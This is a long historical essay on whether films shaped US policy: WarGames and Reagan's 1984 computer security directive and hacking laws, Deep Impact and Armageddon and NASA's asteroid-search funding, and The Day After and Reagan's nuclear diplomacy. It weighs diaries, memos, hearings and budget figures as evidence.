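To oversee this work, Reagan created a steering group of cabinet members and other senior officials, led by his national security adviser, and a working committee below it, the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee. The Secretary of Defense was responsible for carrying out the committee's policies. Under him, the "national manager" was the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The director could examine government systems for weaknesses,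 approve all standards and equipment for securing them, and review departments' security budgets every year. The NSA also provided most of the committee's permanent staff.

Kaplan overstates the directive when he writes that it put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, including business and personal ones. It gave the agency no power to compel private companies, and other departments could refuse to let it examine their facilities. But it did require the committee to identify private systems whose loss could damage national security, so a congressman who distrusted the NSA could reasonably have wondered how long companies' cooperation would stay voluntary.

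The directive has little in common with the film. The version the government has released, which is missing at least one paragraph, contains nothing about nuclear weapons, accidental war or teenagers. It is aimed at "the hostile intelligence threat". David Scott Lewis, the hacker who was a model for the film's hero, told MEL Magazine that after Reagan saw *WarGames*, both superpowers took more of their systems offline and put more people in control of weapons. He offers no evidence, and the released text orders neither change.

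Kaplan's account of who answered Reagan's question, if correct, would explain the difference. Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, a former NSA analyst who was the assistant secretary of defense for communications and intelligence. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and concluded that those countries could someday do the same to the United States. He became the main author of NSDD-145, and he was thinking about foreign spies rather than the teenage hacker who had prompted Reagan's question.

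### Willis Ware's warning

The film's hero gets into the computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, by having his modem dial every number in an area code until another computer answers. The plot depends on this, but Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, weren't sure the military would leave such a machine connected to public telephone lines. Lasker lived a few blocks from the RAND Corporation, so he called its public affairs office, which sent them to Willis Ware.

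Ware was well placed to advise the writers because he had helped to design the software for the real NORAD computer. He told them that the machine was supposed to be closed, but that some officers liked to work from home on weekends and left a port open, so anyone who dialed the right number could get in.

Ware had described the general problem in April 1967, when the Defense Department was about to build the ARPAnet, the precursor to the internet. His paper, "Security and Privacy in Computer Systems", argued that a computer was fairly safe when isolated in a locked room, but that once many people could reach it from unprotected places, someone with the right skills could break in and move freely between unclassified and secret files.

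Kaplan says that Ware's warnings went unheeded for decades, but also that Vessey could reply so quickly because a few scientists and spies already understood the threat. Both statements can be true if the people who understood the warnings had no power to turn them into national policy. Ware sat on the NSA's scientific advisory board and was an old friend of Latham's. Reagan's question then went through Vessey to Latham, who already knew the answer, partly from Ware.

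A second insider influenced the film. When the writers toured NORAD, its commander, General James Hartinger, invited them for a drink and told them how much he liked their message about keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. He complained that the Defense Department kept pressing him to speed things up by taking people out of the process. *WarGames* therefore contains warnings from two people who knew the system, Ware's about open ports and Hartinger's about automation. In Kaplan's account, Reagan picked up on Ware's warning, while in Weinberg's account he took the film mainly as a warning about nuclear war.

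### Was a new directive already on its way?

President Jimmy Carter issued a directive on protecting telecommunications, PD/NSC-24, in November 1977. It made the Defense Department responsible for information related to national security and the Commerce Department responsible for the rest. NSDD-145 replaced Carter's directive. The question is whether officials would have replaced it without the film.

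The best evidence is an early draft of Reagan's directive in the CIA's files, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The agency's catalogue dates it September 1, 1983. According to a routing sheet filed with it, addressed to the CIA's deputy director and dated September 7, NSC staff member Ken deGraffenreid had convened a small working group to rewrite Carter's directive, with people from Defense, the NSA, Commerce, Treasury and the CIA. At its first meeting, on August 29, members received a draft that the NSA had prepared. They received the version in the file at a second meeting on September 6.

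Neither the draft nor the sheet mentions *WarGames*, Reagan's question or Vessey. The official who wrote the sheet saw the work as a continuation of earlier telecommunications policy, and described it as a revision of the 1977 policy. He wanted to avoid repeating what had happened with NSDD-97, another of Reagan's telecommunications directives, which the White House had issued without properly consulting the departments.

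The timing is still consistent with Kaplan's account. The working group met less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, which Kaplan writes set off a series of memos, working groups and studies. A CIA official may not have known why the NSC staff had decided to act that summer, or may not have thought a film worth mentioning to the deputy director. The routing sheet is therefore weak evidence either way. An NSA draft from before June 1983 would be strong evidence against the film's influence, but the sheet shows only when the NSA handed out its draft, not when it began writing it.

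One sentence on the sheet supports Kaplan's claim that NSDD-145 was something new. The official notes that including computers "significantly changes the scope" of the policy, and Carter's directive had been about telecommunications. If the film made a difference, it was most likely in the decision to add computers. Officials could have revised a six-year-old telecommunications policy for many reasons, but they decided to add computers in the same summer that the president asked a question about them.

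There were other reasons to add computers to the policy. In 1981 the Defense Department had set up a Computer Security Center at the NSA, which in August 1983 published detailed criteria for judging how secure a computer was. That work had begun long before the screening. Civilian agencies had rules too. A 1978 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget had ordered federal agencies to run computer security programs, and under the September draft, the office was to bring that memorandum into line with the new policy. The NSA also stood to gain a great deal of authority if the White House treated computers as part of communications.

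Even without the film, Carter's directive would probably have been replaced within a few years by one that covered computers, because the technology was moving in that direction and a powerful agency wanted the change. The film most plausibly affected the timing, since a question from the president gives officials who already want a policy a reason to hurry and an argument to use with colleagues who object.

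The film explains even less about the twelve months between the first draft and the signature. The changes between drafts suggest that the departments spent much of that time bargaining over the NSA's role, which the routing sheet already calls "controversial". The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* is an undated draft, presumably a later one because its wording is close to the final version. It lets the NSA's director approve the computer security standards that the Commerce Department issued for public use. The signed version gives that power to the steering group, adds the Attorney General to the group, and forbids the NSA to monitor an agency's communications without informing the agency's head. It also only offers help with the security of certain private information, which the draft calls a national responsibility.

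Latham's office gained from the bargaining. The undated draft would have let any representative of the Secretary of Defense chair the new committee. The signed directive gives the chair to the assistant secretary for communications and intelligence, the post Latham held in 1983.

### The film in Congress

*WarGames* was a hit in the summer of 1983, so members of Congress could have learned about it without Reagan. A House science subcommittee held hearings on computer security that September and October, almost a year before he signed the directive, and watched a clip from the film. Bankston told MEL Magazine that lawmakers described the film as a realistic picture of the threat they were trying to address. He treats the anti-hacking laws as a second result of *WarGames*, separate from the directive.

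It is hard to say what the film contributed, because Congress also had a real case to consider. Over the summer the FBI had identified a group of young people in Milwaukee, known as the 414s after the local area code, who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. One member, 17-year-old Neal Patrick, testified at the September hearing, and the film gave reporters and congressmen a ready way to describe him. The 414s might have got less attention without the film, but a break-in at Los Alamos would have made the news anyway.

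The idea of a federal law was also older than the film. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a computer-crime bill in 1977, but Congress had not passed it. In October 1984, Congress passed a large crime bill that made it a federal offense to break into a computer to obtain classified information or financial records, or to tamper with a government machine. Two years later, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act extended the law to more kinds of fraud and damage. This looks like Kingdon's policy window. A proposal had existed for years, and then a popular film and a real crime made the problem easy to explain. Because the two came within a few months of each other, nobody can say with much confidence which mattered more.

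*WarGames* may also have drawn attention to the wrong kind of intruder. In 1986 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that insiders were a greater risk to federal computers than hackers were. Ware's explanation of how the film's hero could get in also involved insiders, because officers who wanted to work from home had left the port open. Bankston says that *WarGames* gave the public its image of the hacker as a young male loner, which he considers partly misleading.

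### What lasted

The NSA's new role outside classified work lasted about three years. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat whom Kaplan calls a fiery advocate of civil liberties, objected to giving an intelligence agency authority over civilian computers and sponsored a bill to override the directive. Congress passed it as the Computer Security Act of 1987. The act made the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, responsible for securing unclassified federal computers and left the NSA with classified and military systems. Carter had ordered a similar division of labor ten years earlier, before WarGames was made.

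In 1990 President George H. W. Bush replaced NSDD-145 with a directive that covered only national security systems. Bankston describes the act Congress passed in 1986 as still the main federal law on hacking, though Lewis, whose exploits helped inspire the film, calls it "something of a joke".

The committee also survived the fight over the NSA. In July 1987 it issued a national policy on controlling access to computers that several people share, so MEL Magazine is wrong to report that privacy concerns prevented it from ever being formed. The 1990 directive gave its work on national security systems to a successor with an almost identical name.

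## Did Deep Impact and Armageddon raise asteroid funding?

In the summer of 1998, Hollywood released two films about a comet or asteroid on course to hit the Earth. The astronauts in *Deep Impact* have about two years to stop a comet the size of New York City. In *Armageddon*, NASA has 18 days to land a crew of oil drillers on an asteroid the size of Texas and blow it in half. *Deep Impact* earned $349 million worldwide and *Armageddon* earned $554 million, according to *"Just Nuke 'Em!" Planetary Defense in the Movies* (Howells, 2021).

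Breaking Defense's *Preventing Asteroid Armageddon*, a 2013 opinion article, gives the usual account of what followed the films. Congress held hearings and raised NASA's budget for finding *near-Earth objects*, asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth, from $1.5 million to $3 million. The increase then led to a new program office. The article doesn't say outright that the films caused any of this, but its order of events suggests it, partly because it dates the real asteroid scare of 1998, the year the films came out, to 1997.

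The two sums and the office are real, but NASA had announced the doubled budget by the day of the hearing, almost six weeks before *Armageddon* opened.

### March to July 1998

The real scare began on March 11, when Brian Marsden announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, would pass very close to the Earth in October 2028. Marsden ran the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects asteroid observations from astronomers around the world. He told the press that a collision was "not entirely out of the question", and the story led the news around the world. In *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, the astronomer Clark Chapman (1999) calculates that Marsden's figures implied at least a one in a thousand chance of a collision.

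Within hours, astronomers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculated that the chance of a collision was effectively zero. Chapman (1998) explained in *Hazard from the Skies?* that observations available since late December had been enough to rule out a collision, but nobody had done the calculation.

*Deep Impact* opened on May 8. The space subcommittee of the House of Representatives held its hearing on May 21, *Armageddon* opened on July 1, and NASA announced the new office on July 14. Some writers have confused this sequence. Howells swaps the two films' release dates. Chapman's *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) places the hearing just before both films, although Chapman testified at it and mentioned *Deep Impact*'s box-office takings in his statement. If the hearing had come first, the films could have influenced it only through advance publicity.

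In the same history, Chapman credits the March scare with reviving Congress's interest, and writes that the subcommittee's staff arranged the hearing hastily. He doesn't say when they started, but with five witnesses to find, they had probably begun before May 8. They may still have liked holding the hearing while a hit film was in theaters. The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?*, published on the day of the hearing, opens with the two films. But it quotes a congressional aide who spoke of "a number of 'fair warnings'", and the examples that follow are all real: craters in Arizona and Yucatán, flattened forests in Siberia, and a comet that hit Jupiter in 1994.

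### What people said at the hearing

The hearing's chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, had plenty of reasons to hold it that had nothing to do with a film. According to *Asteroids* (1998), a memo by Barbara Cherry of NASA's legislative affairs office, he accused NASA of not "walking the talk". He complained that it could find $50 million for a project the Vice President wanted, which would send pictures of the Earth into people's living rooms, but not a few million to look for asteroids. He also suggested that some of the $1.4 billion for Mission to Planet Earth, another NASA program, might do more good if spent on the search. And he hoped Congress would revive Clementine II, an asteroid probe that President Clinton had vetoed.

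The senior Democrat, George Brown, had been pressing NASA on the subject since 1990. Another Democrat, Ralph Hall, said the hearing would be a waste of time unless it led to action, and he and Rohrabacher told each witness to write a two-page plan. Tim Roemer said Chapman had given the evening news its sound bite with his warning that a mile-wide asteroid could hit the Earth tomorrow without anyone knowing it was coming.

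Cherry's memo doesn't mention a film, but this is only weak evidence that nobody brought one up, because she was summarizing a hearing whose printed record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The threat and the opportunity of asteroids and other near-earth objects* (1998), runs to 122 pages. Chapman's written statement, *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* (1998), names *Deep Impact* four times.

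Chapman mostly used *Deep Impact* to show what the subcommittee should not worry about. A comet as big as the one in the film hits the Earth perhaps once in 100 million years, and people could do little about it. An asteroid about a mile wide is hundreds of times more likely to hit and could still kill billions of people, mainly by dimming the sunlight and ruining harvests. Astronomers had found only about 245 of an estimated 2,000 objects more than a kilometer across. Chapman told the subcommittee that finding 90 percent of them would take nearly a century at the current rate.

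He also believed *Deep Impact* had already earned more at the box office than the whole search would cost. The film gave him a good comparison, but he had been arguing for a search since the 1980s.

### NASA had already promised the money

At the hearing Carl Pilcher, who ran NASA's solar system exploration, testified that the search budget "has been doubled to $3 million". The *Christian Science Monitor* reported that day that NASA was already spending $3 million, and Chapman's statement also mentioned recent press reports of an increase. So the hearing can't have caused the doubling, and *Deep Impact* had been in theaters for only thirteen days by then.

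Chapman's history gives a more likely origin for the funding increase. Early in 1998, Pilcher set out to increase NASA's interest in near-Earth objects, and appointed a panel to hear from the search teams and recommend improvements. The panel met in Houston on March 17, which happened to be six days after Marsden's announcement, so it added the false alarm to its agenda. Attendees argued that about $4 million a year might be enough to find 90 percent of the large objects in twenty years. NASA then said it would roughly double its spending, which had been between $1.4 million and $1.8 million a year.

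The 90 percent target was older still. NASA managers and advisers discussed the danger at a meeting in Colorado in May 1997, and NASA then adopted the target in its strategic plan, with a deadline of ten years. Chapman connects NASA's growing interest to two bright comets, Hyakutake in 1996 and Hale-Bopp in 1997. NBC also broadcast *Asteroid*, an expensive miniseries that critics disliked, in the spring of 1997, but Chapman doesn't suggest that it influenced anyone at NASA.

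None of these accounts says when NASA approved the extra money, and the search teams may not have received it by the autumn. Chapman wrote in October 1998 that, as far as he knew, no concrete increase had yet occurred, which is hard to reconcile with Pilcher's testimony. He didn't work for a search team and may have missed it. But if he was right, the increase credited to the films had been promised but not delivered by the time both had left most theaters.

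The office has a similar history. On the day of the hearing, NASA's Tom Morgan told The Christian Science Monitor that, because of the Houston meeting, the agency was evaluating proposals for an office to coordinate the searches. NASA's July announcement (1998) quotes Pilcher saying that the agency needed "a more formal focusing" of its tracking to reach its goals. The office would also handle communication between astronomers and the public if anyone found a dangerous object. That communication had gone wrong in March, and it isn't a problem in either film. NASA put the office at JPL and expected the lab to hire no significant additional staff.

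JPL's *Twenty years of planetary defense* (2018) begins with the asteroid 1997 XF11 and attributes NASA's near-Earth object office to a 1998 request from Congress to find 90 percent of the large near-Earth objects. It doesn't mention the films. The omission proves little by itself, since a government laboratory might prefer not to credit Hollywood, but it is consistent with the evidence from 1998.

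### Spaceguard

Fiction had influenced the search for asteroids long before 1998. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973), an object from space devastates northern Italy, and the world responds by setting up a survey called Spaceguard to find others. A NASA committee later used Clarke's name for the real survey it was formed to design.

NASA formed the committee because astronomers and engineers had lobbied Congress, not because of Clarke's novel. In 1989 Chapman and another astronomer, David Morrison, published *Cosmic Catastrophes*, which had a chapter on the danger. That June, Morrison met about 25 congressional staff members, including Terry Dawson, who worked for Brown's committee. The main professional society of aerospace engineers was also lobbying for a better search. In 1990 Dawson, at Brown's request, drafted language directing NASA to study how to find threatening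 asteroids and how to deflect them.

Morrison chaired the first study. Its 1992 report proposed six new telescopes, which would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run for 25 years. NASA did very little in response. It had reportedly set aside $1.5 million for improving the existing searches, but by the time it awarded the grants in 1993, less than $500,000 was left. The official in charge thought the subject competed with the basic research he preferred.

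A real collision had more effect on Congress than on NASA. In July 1994, pieces of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark spots as large as the Earth, which people could see through backyard telescopes. Congress asked for a new plan before the last piece had hit. A group led by the astronomer Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, proposed a cheaper one in 1995, at about $60 million in total. NASA sent it to Congress but recommended against starting because its budget was under pressure.

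NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (2008) lists congressional statements or hearings on asteroids in 1991, 1993 and 1994. By 1998, Congress had been raising the issue for years and two committees had written plans. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was ready but the policy window had not yet opened. Seeing a comet hit Jupiter had not persuaded NASA to pay for the search, so it would be surprising if a film could.

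### Laughter before and after the films

According to Kirby, the scientists who advised the two films hoped to reduce the giggle factor. Columnists had mocked Vice President Dan Quayle for expressing concern about asteroids in a speech, and he reportedly became angry with the aide who had arranged it. In 1992, newspapers ridiculed a meeting at Los Alamos where weapons scientists discussed using missile defense technology against asteroids. Chapman thinks the giggle factor was partly why NASA avoided the subject.

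*Deep Impact*'s advisers included Eugene Shoemaker, his wife and colleague Carolyn, and the planetary scientist Josh Colwell. Chapman says they tried to make the film scientifically accurate, and he thinks they largely succeeded.

More people had heard of the danger from asteroids by the end of 1998. In a survey from early 1993, only a quarter of the public had heard of it. Chapman wrote after the films that few people remained unaware of it, though he cited no new survey. In 1999 he called the danger "a common cultural touchstone" and attributed this to the March 1998 scare and then the two films.

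It is unclear whether officials joked less about asteroid risk after the films. According to SpaceNews, Representative Anthony Weiner said at a 2002 hearing that people had assumed for too long that the worst asteroid risk was a sequel to "flops like Deep Impact or Armageddon", although neither film was a flop. He argued that a country able to put $100 million into a summer film could afford to give NASA what it needed. In 2013 Senator Ted Cruz opened another hearing by wishing that Bruce Willis, the star of Armageddon, could join the panel. A witness at that hearing, writing in Breaking Defense, took this as a friendly way to draw attention to the issue, but thought some decision-makers had trouble telling the film from the facts.

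Weiner and Cruz both used a joke about the films to introduce a danger they took seriously, which suggests that the films made the subject easier to bring up. The films also gave people something new to laugh at, and in 2019 NASA's head still had to tell audiences that asteroids weren't a Hollywood subject. A reporter even suspected Marsden of inventing the March scare to promote one of the films, a suspicion Chapman calls unfounded.

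### Spending since 1998

If the films had made officials permanently more willing to pay for asteroid searches, spending should have kept rising after 1998, or at least for the next few budgets. The table's figures for 2008 to 2019 come from Dreier (2019), *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. The earlier figures come from Chapman, Pilcher's testimony and Spaceflight Now's *Panel*, and the last from Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*.

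| Year | NASA spending (millions of dollars) | Films, real events and mandates |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Under 0.5 in new grants | Spaceguard report the year before |
| Before the 1998 increase | 1.4 to 1.8 | Comet hits Jupiter (1994) |
| 1998 | 3 | 1997 XF11; *Deep Impact*; *Armageddon*; request from Congress |
| 2002 | About 4 | House hearing |
| 2008 | 3.3 | Law of 2005 orders a larger search |
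| 2009 | 3.7 | |
| 2011 | 7.8 | White House plans to send astronauts to an asteroid (2010) |
| 2012 | 20.4 | |
| 2014 | 40.5 | Plan to move an asteroid near the Moon; meteor explodes over Russia (2013) |
| 2018 | 76 | Work on a spacecraft to deflect an asteroid |
| 2019 | 157 | $98 million of this for the same spacecraft |
| 2022 | About 150 | *Don't Look Up* (December 2021); the spacecraft hits its target |

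The asteroid budget hardly changed in the decade after the films. The $3.3 million NASA spent in 2008 was worth less, after inflation, than the $3 million Pilcher had promised in 1998.

In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across by 2020, but provided no money for the work. The bill, described in the House Committee on Science's report *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005), was named after the congressman who began pressing the issue in 1990. According to eWeek's *No Funds Existing for Deadly Asteroid Discovery*, a later report found that neither Congress nor the White House had asked for any funding, so NASA was taking money from its other programs.

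The clearest test came on November 8, 2007, at another hearing of the House space subcommittee. AFP's *NASA pressed to avert catastrophic Deep Impact* (2007) reports that members attacked the $4.1 million budget as too small for the task they had set in 2005. Rohrabacher argued that the cost was minimal when "it may be the entire planet that is destroyed". Scott Pace, who ran NASA's program analysis, replied that the agency could do no more given its "constrained resources" and existing goals. AFP's reporter noted that the search had captured the public imagination through the two films. NASA still declined to spend more, even though the search by then had famous films, a legal mandate and supporters in both parties.

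The large increases began in 2010, when the White House asked for about $20 million for the following year. Dreier, who works on space policy for the Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for asteroid searches, argues that the reasons for searching had not changed since 2005, but NASA's human spaceflight program had. President Obama had canceled a plan to return to the Moon and wanted astronauts to visit an asteroid instead, so NASA needed to find a suitable one. Its budget request described near-Earth objects as possible "destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". A scientific report on the danger, published early that year, gave the request some support. Congress did not provide the full amount until 2012.

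The next doubling, in 2014, had a similar cause. NASA proposed to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon, and justified more spending on the search as a way to choose the target. A meteor had exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 and injured about 1,200 people, but Dreier thinks it is unlikely to have caused the increase, because the White House had already settled the budget request.

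The biggest jump in funding came from the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft that NASA built to knock an asteroid off course. Congress began funding it before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier suspects this had to do with the Maryland laboratory managing the mission, which was finishing another spacecraft and had no other planetary missions coming up.

Dreier's account is persuasive for the first two increases because NASA gave the reason in its budget requests, before anyone knew the outcome. His explanation for the DART increase is an inference, but even if it's wrong, that increase came nearly twenty years after *Deep Impact* and well before *Don't Look Up*.

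Real asteroids can still get officials' attention quickly. In early 2025, astronomers briefly put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at 3.1 percent. The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) reports that when interest was near its peak, Jared Isaacman, President Trump's choice to run NASA, wrote that planetary defense seemed "disproportionately underfunded". At a House hearing in May, one member suggested that NASA might need to spend more, while the White House was proposing cuts to NASA's science budget.

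### How much the films can account for

The films probably had little to do with the 1998 funding increase. NASA had the target in 1997, Pilcher called the meeting before the March scare, and the agency had announced the money within two weeks of the first film's release. The scare is more likely than the films to have prompted the hearing and shaped the office's duties. The increase was also small, at about $1.5 million a year, or around one percent of what NASA spent on planetary defense in 2019.

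The films' advance publicity is harder to rule out as an influence. NASA officials must have known that two expensive asteroid films were coming, and someone may have worried about looking unprepared in the summer of 1998. NASA's internal budget papers from that spring could settle this.

Films may also have influenced voters more slowly, by making the idea of monitoring asteroids familiar. In a 2023 Pew survey cited by Popular Science, 60 percent of Americans wanted it to be a top priority for NASA, more than chose any other goal. Members of Congress now cite this support, and for 2023 they gave NASA's planned asteroid-hunting telescope $90 million when the agency had asked for only $40 million. But Pew didn't ask people where they got their opinions, which the Chelyabinsk meteor and DART's impact with an asteroid could also have influenced.

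## What Reagan took from The Day After, and what officials took from A House of Dynamite

*The Day After*, a television film that ABC broadcast on November 20, 1983, shows a nuclear war from the point of view of people in and around Lawrence, Kansas. A surgeon, a farming family planning a wedding, and an airman from a missile base follow news of a crisis over Berlin. Then they see American missiles rising from the fields and know that Soviet missiles will soon arrive. In *A House of Dynamite*, a thriller that reached Netflix in October 2025, the military detects a single missile heading for Chicago and fails to shoot it down. The president has a few minutes to decide whether to strike back and against whom.

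Officials left better records of their reactions to these two films than to most. Reagan wrote about The Day After in his diary, one of his aides wrote a memo on how to exploit it, and the Pentagon's missile defense agency wrote a memo about A House of Dynamite. These records let us compare what people already believed with the lesson they took from each film.

### What Reagan wrote

Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David on the morning of October 10, 1983, six weeks before the public did. According to Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023), ABC's legal department had sent the film to the White House on request, and Brandon Stoddard, the executive who came up with the film, found out afterwards.

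In that day's diary entry, Reagan called the film "powerfully done" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He wrote that ABC had not yet sold any of its 25 advertising spots and that he could see why. He couldn't say whether the film would help the "anti nukes". He concluded that the country must do "all we can to have a deterrent" and make sure a nuclear war never happened.

Reagan's diary has nothing about *WarGames* for the weekend he saw it, so *The Day After* seems to have made more of an impression on him. How his reaction comes across depends on how much of the entry is quoted. The headline of Far Out's *The TV movie that changed the course of the Cold War* uses only the words about the film being effective and depressing, which makes it sound as if Reagan had lost faith in nuclear weapons. Gizmodo concludes that he thought the film validated his tough policy toward the Soviet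 Union. The full entry fits Gizmodo's reading better, because it calls for a deterrent, an arsenal strong enough to discourage an attack, and Reagan was already building one. But in the same sentence he also wrote of never having a nuclear war, a wish the film's director could have shared.

On November 18, two days before the broadcast, Reagan wrote about the film again. He said he knew it was "anti-nuke" propaganda, "but we're going to take it over" and say it showed why the administration must keep doing what it was doing.

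The same entry describes "a most sobering experience" in the Situation Room, where Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General Vessey briefed Reagan on the complete plan for responding to a nuclear attack. Reagan had asked for the briefing in October 1981, and the Joint Chiefs had been working on it for two years, so the film did not prompt it.

Some writers quote a longer version of Reagan's diary entry about the war plan briefing. *Apocalypse Now — and Then*, Lauder's review of David Craig's book *Apocalypse Television*, repeats a passage from the book presented as Reagan's diary. The passage says that events in the war plan resembled those in the ABC movie and could lead to the end of civilization. The Reagan Foundation's text of the entry contains neither remark. The extra words closely match a passage in Reagan's 1990 memoir, *An American Life*. So Reagan did connect the film with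 the war plan, but the written evidence comes from seven years later, when he knew how his dealings with the Soviet Union had turned out.

In the most conciliatory part of the November 18 entry, which is not about the film, Reagan wrote that he and his Secretary of State, George Shultz, had discussed setting up a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. Reagan thought the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them nobody intended to attack. In the next few lines he turned to the film, which he treated as a public relations problem. He used *The Day After* to support the existing policy, which makes it harder to credit the film with the conciliatory ideas earlier in the entry.

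### Taking the film over

Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, an agreement by both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, tried to use the film for their own purposes before Reagan did. *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how they obtained advance copies, organized viewing parties and wrote a manual for members whom local stations might interview. One activist boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue".

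Stoddard described the film as apolitical. Its makers had turned down the Defense Department's help because the department insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for the war. But Overpeck found that the screenwriter, Edward Hume, had relied only on sources that favored a freeze or disarmament or stressed how destructive nuclear war would be. The director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was paying millions for a broadcast that would "call Ronald Reagan a liar".

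He meant the lie that Americans could easily survive a nuclear war. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense, had recommended sheltering in ditches covered with doors and dirt, and promised that everyone would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around".

On November 3, 1983, Kevin Hopkins, who ran the White House Office of Policy Information, sent a memo titled *The Day After* to Edwin Meese, one of Reagan's closest advisers. Hopkins had seen the film the day before and found it "both well-done and powerful". He urged Meese and the president to watch it as soon as possible if they hadn't already, apparently unaware that Reagan had seen it more than three weeks earlier.

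Hopkins suggested that Reagan speak on television for five minutes just before the film, because a speech earlier in the week might enlarge its audience. In the draft he attached, Reagan would agree that nuclear war was horrifying and then blame the Soviet Union for the lack of progress in arms talks. He would argue that everything in the film could still happen under a nuclear freeze, since both sides would keep thousands of warheads. He would then turn to the missile defense plan he had announced in March and express the hope that some day soon "nuclear attacks like the one in this movie would not be possible".

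Hopkins also drafted an article for *The Wall Street Journal* advising supporters of a strong defense not to mock the film's dialogue, attack ABC for showing it or complain about its politics. He also advised them not to deny that a nuclear war could happen or argue about exactly how much damage it would do. He conceded that the film showed nobody could win such a war, but he saw an opportunity in this. Once everyone agreed on how terrible a nuclear war would be, the argument could move on to how to prevent one, where he thought Reagan had the better case.

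Hopkins then rewrote the plot. In the film, the Soviets close off West Berlin and Western forces try to break the blockade. NATO uses a nuclear weapon against advancing Soviet troops, and the war spreads until the United States and the Soviet Union are in ruins. Hopkins kept these events but gave them a new beginning, in which Reagan declares a freeze and cancels the new American missiles for Europe, which emboldens the Soviets. "The script could have been written just as credibly this way," he wrote. Yudkowsky later made a similar argument about fictional evidence. It also applies to Hopkins's version, which was no better as evidence against a freeze than the film was as evidence for one.

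Secretary of State George Shultz spoke for the administration in a live discussion that ABC aired right after the film. The other guests included the astronomer Carl Sagan, who had recently warned that even a small nuclear war might devastate the climate, and Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state. According to The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America*, Kissinger dismissed the film as an "orgy" of emotionalism. He warned that if Americans scared themselves to death, the Soviet Union might conclude that they had disarmed themselves morally and psychologically.

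About 100 million people watched the broadcast, but Overpeck concludes that it had little effect on public opinion about a freeze, which as many as eight in ten Americans had already supported in 1982. Reagan didn't mention *The Day After* in his diary for that Sunday. He wrote about Israeli air raids and missing his wife, who had left for Phoenix. He had watched an Errol Flynn movie, *Robin Hood*, that afternoon.

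### Did the film turn Reagan toward negotiation?

On January 16, 1984, eight weeks after the broadcast, Reagan gave a speech that surprised people who knew him for calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire". He said the two countries had common interests, above all avoiding war and reducing arms, and that he supported getting rid of all nuclear weapons.

The political scientist Beth Fischer's book *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) centers on the timing of this change. Reagan's speech came fourteen months before Mikhail Gorbachev, whom many accounts credit with ending the Cold War, took power in March 1985, so Gorbachev can't explain it. Fischer looked for the cause in the autumn of 1983. On September 1, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing everyone on board. In October, Reagan watched *The Day After*. In early November, NATO rehearsed the release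 of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, which some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for a real attack, though historians still disagree about how alarmed they were. Reagan then received the briefing on the war plan. Fischer argues that these events together convinced him that a nuclear war could start by accident or misunderstanding.

Other writers make stronger claims about the film's influence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called it "a turning point for foreign policy". Meyer argues in *Twelve Words That Changed My Life* that Reagan came to power believing in a "winnable" nuclear war and that the film changed his mind.

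Reagan had publicly rejected the belief that a nuclear war could be won a year and a half before he saw the film. In a Boston Review article, Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, quotes Reagan telling a press conference in March 1982 that he didn't believe there could be any winners. The following month Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Meyer may have been thinking of Reagan's officials, since Reagan himself recalled that some people at the Pentagon thought in terms of winning.

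Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons predated his presidency. Lettow (2006), in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, traces it to 1945, when Reagan planned to read an antinuclear poem at a Hollywood rally until Warner Brothers, the studio that employed him, told him he couldn't take part. Lettow argues that Reagan never stopped wanting to abolish nuclear weapons, and that he saw missile defense as a way to do it. His administration's secret directives from 1982 and early 1983 already listed negotiating with the Soviets as one of its basic objectives.

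Lettow admires Reagan, but James Graham Wilson, a historian at the State Department, started out doubtful and came to agree with Lettow after years of working with the records. In *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter*, Wilson (2025) cites a speech to the Japanese parliament in which Reagan described his dream of seeing nuclear weapons "banished from the face of the Earth". Reagan gave that speech in November 1983, the month after he watched the film, so the film may have influenced it, and the statements from 1982 are better evidence.

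Wittner thinks the pressure for negotiation came from the peace movement. Huge crowds in Western Europe were demonstrating against the American missiles due to arrive there in late 1983, and allied governments told Washington they needed to see serious talks. Congress also wanted progress on arms control before it would pay for the MX missile, and Reagan described *WarGames* at meetings about that bargain. By March 1983 Shultz had persuaded Reagan to offer a compromise on the missiles in Europe. When the offer failed and the protests grew, Reagan decided to make the January speech.

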